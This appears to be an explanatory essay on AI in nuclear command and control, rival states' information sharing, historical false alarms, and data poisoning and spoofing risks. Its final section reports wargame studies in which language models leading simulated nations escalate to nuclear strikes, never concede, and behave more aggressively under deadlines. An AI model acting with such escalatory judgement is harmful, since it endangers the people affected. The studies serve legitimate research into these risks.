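# Sharing information about AI risks between rival states to stabilise military command and control

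## Nuclear command and control, AI and the exchange of information between rivals

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and communication links that warn a government of attack, support its decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and carry the order to its forces. All nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) have such a system and keep most of it secret. Some are now adding artificial intelligence to these systems or to the military networks that feed them. A rival has trouble telling what the new software does and whether it works. If something odd happens, the rival may also have trouble telling a fault from an attack.

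Rivals could reduce that uncertainty by telling each other some of what they know. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union shared information about missile launches and encounters at sea, among other things. Sharing information about AI is harder, partly because a commander's own staff may not understand how the software reaches its answers.

### From a warning to an order

When a missile leaves its silo, infrared sensors on satellites detect its hot exhaust, and ground radars pick it up later, once it has climbed above their horizon. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a study for the European Leadership Network think tank, divides early warning into detection, warning (alerting the people who need to know) and attack characterisation (working out how many missiles are coming, from where and towards what). Software merges the data from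 the different sensors, and officers judge whether the result shows a real attack.

Their assessment goes to the leader, who chooses among options that planners prepared long before. In the United States, Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces, and the regional commands nominate and vet targets, the defence secretary approves the plans, and the president alone decides. In India, only a political council can authorise use, and an executive council advises it. The order then goes out in code over several routes, and crews authenticate it before acting.

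Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises and only minutes in others. Decisions must be made within minutes mostly under launch on warning, the practice of firing one's own missiles after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Neighbouring states can have even less time. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the May 2025 conflict with India, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

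Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has no clear boundary. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, by Shanahan's account, and far more ordinary military networks feed into them or could. In China, "NC3" refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the US definition covers the whole infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Chinese and US delegations could therefore agree on a sentence about NC3 but understand it differently.

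### Always and never

Designers of these systems must ensure that the weapons always work when the legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. If a rival doubts that the weapons would work when ordered, it may come to believe that a surprise attack could escape retaliation. If the weapons can work without a legitimate order, a technical fault or a rogue officer could start a nuclear war.

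Most design choices that help ensure nuclear weapons can be used when ordered make unauthorised or mistaken use harder to prevent, and vice versa. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, but a crew that cannot receive the code cannot carry out a genuine order either. Storing warheads apart from missiles, which analysts long assumed China did in peacetime, has a similar effect. India has moved some of its Agni missiles into canisters that allow crews to fit the warheads in advance, which makes the force quicker to use but removes a barrier to mistaken use. Launch on warning lets a state fire its land-based missiles before they are destroyed on the ground, but a false warning could lead it to launch by mistake.

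Nuclear warning software can produce false positives, which report attacks that are not happening, and false negatives, which miss real ones. With a given set of sensors, lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. Because real attacks are so rare, nearly all the alarms from even a very good detector will be false. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system catches every attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in ten thousand, about 100 of every 101 alarms will be false.

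Human checks matter because automated warning systems can give false alarms. In September 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned.

### Where AI enters the chain

Saltini recounts that both superpowers automated parts of early warning, missile targeting and the logistics of launch orders during the Cold War, and that both soon found the warning systems were prone to false alarms and needed people to verify the alarms. Those programs followed rules written by engineers, so an engineer could in principle find out why an alarm had sounded. Most current AI uses deep learning, in which a program adjusts a vast number of internal values to fit examples, and nobody can easily trace how it arrives at a particular answer. It also needs examples to learn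 from, and there have been very few nuclear crises.

The difference between older and newer AI explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Saltini wrote in 2023 that nuclear powers had already put AI into NC3, referring mostly to older, rule-based AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he was referring mostly to newer AI.

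Saltini also collected statements about the uses of AI at each stage from official documents and independent experts in five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and Russia). The table shows those from official documents as of 2023.

| Stage | What AI does or could do | Governments whose own documents mention it, per Saltini |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Pick out launches in sensor data and estimate the type of attack | France; the US and China state only that they want better warning |
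| Intelligence and data fusion | Combine satellite, radar and other data and flag unusual activity | US, UK, France |
| Decision support | Summarise a situation and compare courses of action | UK, France, China; the US mentions advanced decision-support technology |
| Targeting | Identify targets and improve missile guidance | US, UK, France, China |
| Communications | Defend links against cyberattack and find working routes for messages | US, France |

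Russia is missing because everything Saltini found on it came from experts outside government. Some caution is needed with the other entries too, because many of the documents are about the armed forces in general and do not mention nuclear weapons.

The consequences of a software error depend on the stage of command and control at which it occurs. If software picks a poor route for a message, another route may still work. Decision-support systems summarise a situation or recommend actions to a commander, who still makes the decision. If such a system describes a crisis wrongly, the commander may choose sensibly but from the wrong options. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this kind of error harder to catch.

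AI output can also reach the leader even if no one has installed AI in NC3. Shanahan's examples are the image-recognition models of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and large language models that staff use to frame a problem. A summary that an analyst drafted with such a tool for another purpose can end up in a nuclear briefing with no label showing that AI was used. Shanahan wants US leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. A government that cannot make such disclosures internally will struggle to give a rival any reliable information about its use of AI.

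### What governments have stated and what outsiders infer

The United States has said the most about AI in nuclear command and control. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. In March 2025 the head of Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. A year later Cotton's successor went further and said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball quoted the remark in a July 2026 speech, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). By this account, AI is already part of the command's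 work, but the remark does not identify which systems use it. The command does a great deal besides warning and launch, so any claim that deep learning is now part of the American warning chain remains an inference.

Britain and France share the American formula. In October 2025 the three governments repeated, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) at the United Nations, their commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the decision itself to warning and analysis. None of the three has specified which actions count as critical. Britain's defence ministry, asked in Parliament in early 2025 about AI in NC3, said only that research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. French officials seldom discuss AI and nuclear weapons together,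 which Saltini explains by their view that the technology is immature and by the traditionally conservative French debate on deterrence.

China's clearest official position is its November 2024 statement with the United States that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This pledge is narrower than the Western one because it does not mention the steps that inform the decision. Most other information about China's approach comes from outsiders. American officials suspect that China is moving towards launch on warning, and Yang Chengjun, a retired colonel of its missile force, has put China's reaction time at "within a few minutes". China is also building a layered network of radars and satellites that would make launch on warning workable. Su and colleagues found nothing that directly ties AI to that effort.

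The official record on Russia is even thinner. The commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because even the AI that the force was introducing for some routine operations needed more study. He thus confirmed that the force is adopting some AI, and he did not rule out replacing the human later. Independent experts describe wider uses, including planning for retaliation and perhaps the semi-automatic transmission of launch orders, but Russia has not confirmed these.

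Of the remaining four nuclear-armed states, Pakistan has endorsed a 2024 international blueprint on military AI that includes human control over nuclear decisions. India's official documents contain little on the subject, although retired Indian officers argue for human oversight. North Korea has taken no clear public position, and neither has Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

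States most recently voted on AI in nuclear command in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications. It also urged nuclear powers to publish doctrines requiring that control and, where national security allows, to inform international forums how they put them into practice. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine, and no nuclear weapon state voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

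Those votes by Britain, France and the United States are better evidence of how the three governments feel about outside supervision than of what they plan to automate. They renewed their pledge of human control in the same statement that explained their opposition, and objected that the text gave too little weight to the benefits of AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which it saw as a step towards "a global governance regime".

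### Stability, escalation and confidence-building

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. Su and colleagues use a broader definition that also requires that no power has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces. The narrower definition is better suited to questions about warning and command systems, which matter most in a crisis, when the size of the arsenals is already fixed.

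Nuclear stability can fail without anyone wanting a nuclear war. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side's deliberate act crosses a line it did not know the other had drawn, and the conflict grows as a result. In May 2025 India struck the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, which lies near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. If Pakistan had mistaken the strike for an attack on its nuclear command and responded accordingly, the escalation would have been inadvertent. Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act, and the Petrov alarm could have caused it. The two kinds of escalation call for different messages. States need to tell rivals about their lines before anyone crosses them, but they can report a malfunction only after it happens, and must then do so quickly.

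Messages of both sorts are confidence-building measures, which reduce uncertainty between rivals without limiting their weapons. These measures are usually voluntary, and include notifications and hotlines like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Arms control in the usual sense does limit weapons, as New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, did until it expired in early 2026. Some agreements fall in between, like the 1972 US-Soviet accord on incidents at sea, which bound both navies to rules of conduct but did not limit their size. A confidence-building measure is easier for a government to accept because it gives up no weapons, but it also leaves its rival's capabilities unchanged.

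### What one rival might tell another

A government with AI in its nuclear command could tell a rival what a system is for. It might state that a program sorts radar returns for human analysts and has no connection to the launch system. Such a statement can be public and stay true for years. Nearly everything governments have said so far is of this type, including the pledges of human control. The doctrines that the General Assembly has asked governments to publish would be too.

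A state could also tell its rival how reliable its warning system is, including how often the system mistakes a space launch for an attack, under what conditions it fails, and how operators test it. A rival that fears an accident would learn much more from these details than from a statement of the system's purpose, but so would a rival looking for a way to blind or deceive the system. This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which the openness needed to prove a claim may also reveal weaknesses that an opponent can exploit.

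A state could also send an incident notification, which tells a rival that a system has just malfunctioned or acted unexpectedly, and what is being done about it. The notification may be useful for only minutes, and the rival has to decide immediately whether to believe it, knowing that an attacker would have good reason to send the same message.

It is still unclear whether sharing such information helps. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising, in which case an honest description of a harmless program might alarm the government that receives it. But if the state says nothing, that government's planners have to guess, and they have good reasons to assume the worst. Anyone setting up or judging such an exchange therefore needs to know when it makes war less likely to tell a rival what a system is for, how reliable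 it is or what has just gone wrong with it.

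## Finding the dangers that better information could reduce

AI could push a crisis towards nuclear war by producing a false warning, leaving leaders less time to decide, or giving them a wrong picture, perhaps based on tampered data, that they trust too readily. Even software that works perfectly could do harm if a government believes that its hidden missiles are no longer safe, or that a rival has handed launch decisions to a machine. A rival knows a great deal about some of these dangers but almost nothing about others.

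### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Militaries have too little experience with modern AI in nuclear systems for anyone to measure its effect on stability, as Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The best evidence about false warnings comes from older computers.

On 9 November 1979, a false missile attack appeared on the screens of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missiles and aircraft approaching North America. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, traces the false alarm to test software that simulated a Soviet strike and somehow got into the live display. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to another summary by the Archive. The same picture appeared in the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers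 and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

But the radar sites reported no missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that relations between the superpowers were fairly calm, so officers were sceptical from the start. Like newspapers at the time, Wright blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls that version a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

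In June 1980 a 46-cent computer chip failed at NORAD. The command's routine messages gave the number of missiles launched as 000, but the fault turned some of the zeros into twos, so Strategic Air Command received reports of 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that the numbers on screens in different command posts did not always match. The raw sensor data showed no launches. NORAD kept its computers running to find the cause, and three days later they produced almost the same false report. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, reports that some crews started their engines again. Defence secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but he trusted "human safeguards"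 to contain it.

The Soviet alarm of September 1983, which Stanislav Petrov judged to be false, began when software misread a satellite's signal in difficult lighting. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve more than a handful of missiles.

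Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm had apparently already gone automatically to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly. At most, the leadership would have issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig's argument about that night is stronger because his evidence covers the whole chain of command and not just one officer. But it is reassuring only about states that wait for explosions before launching, not about those that launch on warning.

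In all three cases the fault was inside the country that received the warning. Moscow could have told Washington only that it had launched nothing, because it did not know that a chip had failed.

A rival can provide much more useful information when its own missiles set off the alarm. In March 1980 American sensors detected two Soviet missiles, one of which seemed as if it might be heading for Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski that officials held a five-minute emergency conference call, which ended when they established that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Advance notice of the launches could have made the call unnecessary if it had reached the people watching the screens. In 1995 a Norwegian notice about a research rocket apparently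 did not reach Russian radar operators.

A country that has a false alarm also has information its rival could use. Soviet leaders learned of the 1979 alarm from the American press, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reports that nobody had told the top American leaders at the time worried Brezhnev most. The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and the Soviet government found this reply unsatisfactory. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. An official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. A prompt explanation of why the American bombers had started their engines would have helped Soviet officers interpret the alert.

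### What a message adds to an alarm

The real error rates of warning systems are secret, so this example uses illustrative numbers. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks, and on days without an attack it raises a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. Over a million days, there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 9% of its alarms (99 of 1,099) would be for real attacks.

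Now suppose the rival can send a message saying "this is a malfunction". It would send this message in 90% of false alarms, but also in 30% of real attacks, to delay retaliation.

| What the commander has | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm, before any message could arrive | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| An alarm and the message | 30 | 900 | 3% |
| An alarm and no message when one was possible | 69 | 100 | 41% |

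The message cuts the chance of an attack from 9% to about 3%. In terms of odds (the chance of an attack divided by the chance that there is none), the rule is:

odds after the message = odds before × (chance of the message in a real attack ÷ chance of the message in a false alarm)

Here the fraction is 30% ÷ 90%, so the message divides the odds by three. If an attacker would send the message just as often as an innocent rival, the fraction is 1 and the message changes nothing, however sincere it sounds. If lying were so hard that only 3% of attackers sent the message, the chance of an attack would fall to about 0.3%. The value of a message therefore depends mostly on how hard it would be for an attacker to send it.

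The table also suggests that an unreliable channel of this kind could be worse than none. If a commander expects a message and none arrives, the estimated chance of an attack rises from 9% to 41%, even though the cause may be a broken cable or an official whom nobody can reach.

The same message also reassures less when the recipient already fears an attack. If the recipient had put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100, the alarm alone would raise that estimate to 91%, and the message would lower it only to 77%. Wright points out that tensions rose sharply within months of the 1979 alarm, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By then, the same images on the screens might have been harder to dismiss.

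A country whose warning system raises an alarm needs a quick way to ask its rival about it, because the rival may not know about the alarm. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) contains a US-Soviet protocol that provided a way to do this. The two governments agreed on short coded messages for six kinds of emergency, and each held the full texts in advance. If one government's warning system detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war, that government could send a code word and a number to request urgent clarification. The other government then had to send any relevant information it had.

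### When two sensors share one AI model

In 1979 and 1980, officers found that the warnings were false by checking the radars and satellites directly, which worked because the faults were in NORAD's computers. In 1979 the screens all showed the same false data from NORAD, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack. In 1980 the mismatched numbers were at least a sign that something was wrong.

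In the same illustrative example, suppose a satellite and a radar both report an attack. If the radar is as accurate as the satellite and their errors are independent, the second report raises the chance of an attack from 9% to 99%. Now suppose one AI model interprets the data from both, and whenever it wrongly finds an attack in the satellite data, it has an 80% chance of making the same mistake with the radar data. The second report then raises the chance only to 11%, even though the commander still sees two sensors in agreement.

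A shared error of this kind is plausible because, as Horowitz notes, developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks. A mistaken assumption in the simulation could then affect how the model processes data from every sensor. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report by the think tank CNAS, lists three main factors that determine the risk: the degree to which AI becomes a single point of failure, the role of humans, and whether AI favours attack or defence.

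Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to estimate the risks of AI in military command and control with event trees, which nuclear regulators use for reactors. An analyst might start with an AI system inventing threat data, then estimate the probability that backup systems fail to correct it and the probability that human operators also miss it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the risk that the error leads to escalation. Saltini and Pan suggest a limit such as 1 accidental launch in 10 million years.

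The calculation is reliable only if it accounts for errors that safeguards share. Suppose an AI system generates false threat data once a year, and the backup and the operator each miss 1 such error in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will miss the same error once in a million years on average, but if the operator views the data through the same model as the backup, the rate could rise to nearly once in a thousand years.

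A rival's message is useful here because it does not depend on the shared model, although it comes from an interested party. A government can also reassure a rival by explaining that its officers can still see the sensor data without any AI in between. But it must test for itself how often its own sensors would fail together, because it cannot learn this from a rival.

### Less time to decide

AI could leave leaders less time to decide by changing the weapons they face or the pace of the war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional time for verifying an attack and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. It argues that hypersonic missiles with AI-enabled guidance cut this to less than ten minutes, because they can manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them. Leaders who are short of time tend to fix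 on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days and had time to discard them.

Horowitz describes a less direct effect. If AI speeds up conventional fighting, a government may fear that it will lose before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might adopt launch on warning, or give lower commanders authority to launch in advance. But software that recognises a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think and to catch a false warning.

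Messages are of little use when there are only minutes left. In October 1979 a radar falsely reported a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon woke Odom at four in the morning, and he told Brzezinski that the experience made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The Department of Defense estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes, and translating an official reply had typically taken about ten. The pre-agreed codes saved some of that time, but someone still had to find out the facts and answer. No exchange between capitals could have helped in the 30 to 45 seconds that Pakistan reportedly had in May 2025.

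Information can reduce this danger only if it arrives before the crisis. A government can announce missile tests and exercises so that the other side's officers have fewer unexplained events to interpret under pressure, but sharing information does not lengthen a missile's flight time. The Soviet Union gained time by planning to retaliate only after the first warheads had exploded, which protected it more than any information from Washington could have. Podvig considers this posture perhaps the most important protection the Soviet Union had against acting on a false alarm.

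### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias makes a false warning more dangerous because the people checking it are more likely to trust it. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted them. Horowitz also blames false confidence in automated identification for incidents in 2003 when American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft.

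Soviet operators knew that their warning systems often failed, and Podvig lists those failures among the reasons why they interpreted odd signals correctly. In the mid-1970s a malfunction automatically ordered about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. A better system could remove the protection that this distrust gave, since an officer who has never seen it make a mistake has little reason to doubt it.

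Horowitz expects overconfidence in AI to be worst early on, while people have little experience with it. After some accidents and disappointments, they may trust it too little even though it has improved, and ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Eventually their trust should match its performance. Horowitz adds that trusting AI slightly too little could be useful in missile warning.

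A state can do little directly about automation bias in a rival's military, because the problem lies in the habits of the rival's staff. It could share examples of conditions that fooled similar software, which would give the rival's operators concrete reasons to doubt their own systems. It could also describe how it trains its officers to question what a screen shows. That might reassure other states, but even an honest account of a drill reveals little about how people will behave when they think a real attack is coming.

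### Poisoned and spoofed data

An attacker can poison an AI system by corrupting its training data, or spoof a working system by feeding it false signals. Su and colleagues warn that corrupted training data could skew the output of decision-support systems, and that the problem could go unnoticed because these systems are opaque.

People can be fooled too. Shanahan fears that an adversary could fake audio or video statements from leaders during a crisis, or use language models to produce disinformation that distorts the indicators analysts watch for signs of war. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

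A rival could help a great deal in exposing a forgery of its own leaders. It knows whether its president gave a speech, and it can say so quickly over a channel that the forger does not control. It could also help when a third party is trying to provoke a war, because both governments would want to find the culprit. Chinese and American experts have identified such provocation as a risk in their discussions of cyberattacks on nuclear command. The 1976 protocol had a code for this sort of case, which a government could use to report interference with its warning systems and ask for an explanation.

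A rival's denial that it poisoned a country's training data is not evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would deny it as readily as an innocent one. An innocent rival usually wouldn't know whether someone else had poisoned the data, so a government has to protect and inspect its training data itself.

### Fear for hidden missiles and submarines

Nuclear powers hide some of their weapons on mobile launchers or submarines so that enough will survive an attack to retaliate. If a government thinks a rival can use AI to find its hidden weapons, it may feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. Shanahan regards the widespread use of AI to track such forces as especially destabilising. According to Horowitz, drones could follow mobile launchers while software combined data from many sources in near real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and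 Britain, could detect submarines on their way to patrol.

Horowitz also explains why this may not be enough to disarm anyone. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and send their positions to its weapons, and the launchers could move before the weapons arrived. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and sensors, and communicating underwater is difficult. Covering even the known passages would take an enormous number of sensors. These are mostly limits of physics and engineering outside AI, so better software alone would not remove them.

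Governments can still react to the fear that their nuclear forces are becoming easier to find. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argued for mobile land-based missiles in case AI and better sensors make US submarines vulnerable. Chinese researchers at Tsinghua University have written that China and Russia increasingly worry about technology for tracking their mobile launchers. States can respond by building more missiles or by preparing to launch on warning.

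Sharing information helps least with the fear that a rival can find one's submarines. A government that says it cannot find its rival's submarines would do little to reassure the rival, because a government that could find them would say the same to keep its advantage. Proving that it could find them would confirm the rival's fear and show the rival what to fix. It could more usefully explain the purpose of a sensor network or exercise that the rival has already noticed, although this would not establish what the network can do.

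### Guessing how much a rival has delegated

A government may overestimate how much a rival has automated and prepare for a system that does not exist. Such uncertainty can last a long time, as it has with Perimeter, a Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Perimeter used special rockets to send launch orders directly to missile silos. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic, with a few officers in a bunker able to start the process, although its popular name, "Dead Hand", suggests that it would have fired by itself. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

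Podvig finds that Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s. They considered switching it on in a period of danger and notifying the adversary, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. The idea lacked support among the leaders. By Podvig's account, the system never operated that way, and someone in the chain of command would have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch.

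Moscow never tried to explain to Washington that Soviet procedures emphasised delayed retaliation. American officials saw the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s as an attempt to gain the ability to strike first. An explanation might have helped, but Podvig doubts that Washington would have believed it, given the scepticism that met the Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

Of these dangers, a rival's information could help most with uncertainty about how much authority it has delegated. Only the rival knows this, and it can explain the general arrangement long before a crisis. It would be useful for the rival to specify whether any system can issue a launch order without a person, and what happens if headquarters loses contact with its forces.

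Some governments may prefer to keep others guessing. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "receipt of reliable data" about a missile launch, which suggests launch on warning. Podvig thinks that Moscow may have included the phrase to make attackers uncertain, and that its actual procedures may still resemble the Soviet ones.

### How serious is the danger?

AI Frontiers argues that researchers worry too much about AI launching nuclear weapons, and that experiments putting language models in command of simulated arsenals give them a role no leader would. Leaders trust their own judgement and will not hand over the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share it, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. Militaries also have little need for AI in nuclear strikes, because the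 targets are large and usually chosen in advance. AI Frontiers adds that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

Horowitz argues that militaries want their weapons to work and stay under control, so they test new systems strictly and have good reason to keep people in charge of early warning. He adds that many predictions of disaster assume militaries will act against these interests.

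These arguments suggest that a government is unlikely to deliberately let a machine decide whether to wage nuclear war. The Chinese procurement study is weaker evidence than the reasoning about leaders' interests, because a military would probably not advertise its most secret nuclear projects.

Shanahan replies that AI can shape what leaders believe without deciding anything. Governments understand the danger of automated launch and can rule it out fairly easily. They will find it harder to trace how an error in an intelligence tool or a conventional sensor network affects the assessment that reaches the president. AI Frontiers argues that no leader would blindly follow a machine's advice, but this assumes the leader knows that the advice came from a machine, which an unlabelled summary would hide. Saltini and Pan similarly think that pledges of human control can create a false sense of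 security, because a person can make the final decision based on wrong information.

Despite its title, the AI Frontiers article agrees with the other side that AI is adding to misperception and shortening the time for decisions, and it expects these effects to make war between humans more likely. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI has a significant place in nuclear command. The article says that militaries are not spending their AI money on nuclear decisions, while the head of US Strategic Command said in 2026 that AI was already integral to the command's mission. Both can be true if the software only helps to prepare the information people use to decide, which is the use that worries Shanahan.

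The danger also varies between countries. Horowitz expects governments to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their forces could survive an attack and retaliate. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting because they feel more vulnerable. They may also have the most to lose by describing their systems to a rival.

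## Testing how AI advice changes a crisis

Before a government decides which of its uses of AI to explain to a rival, it needs to know which ones could push a crisis towards war. Real crises offer very little evidence, so researchers have simulated them. In most of the experiments, large language models (programs that generate text) lead imaginary countries or advise real ones. In a few, people with relevant experience handle an imaginary crisis involving AI. Only one experiment, with 29 players, varied what the players knew about the rival's AI.

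### The first simulations, in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated relations among eight fictional countries over 14 days. In each simulation, one of five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat or GPT-4-Base) played all eight countries. Each day the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

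The researchers scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later reused the design, reports that the scores ran from −2 for steps such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation, and that the original team ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated the most. Developers use this training partly to make models less harmful.

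Companies have long since replaced these models, but the tendency also predates them. Rivera and colleagues cite 2021 research by Emery that found wargames relying heavily on computers were more likely to lead to nuclear use. One suggested reason was that computer models took too little account of the non-material harms of war.

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". The comparison is valuable because most experiments with language models have no human players and so cannot show whether people would have done better.

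### Nuclear crises between rival models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Each then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne gave each action an escalation score, which the models could not see. Nuclear warnings began at 125, the first nuclear strike scored 450 and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000.

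In 95% of the games at least one side reached 450 or more, and in 76% at least one reached 850, a threat to destroy major cities. The true share of games with tactical nuclear use may be lower than the 95% Payne reports, because that figure also counts two actions above 450 that were only threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and random accidents built into the game caused the other two.

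No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and strikes. For actions at 450 or above, the figure is 18% in Payne's main text and 14% in the appendix.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. In open-ended games, it lost all four matches against the other models and reached 450 in only 17% of its games. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached 450 every time and won six of its eight games. A government that had tested the model only in slow-moving crises might have told a rival in good faith that its software tended towards restraint.

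Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the models were told that the enemy might launch a nuclear attack within hours and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

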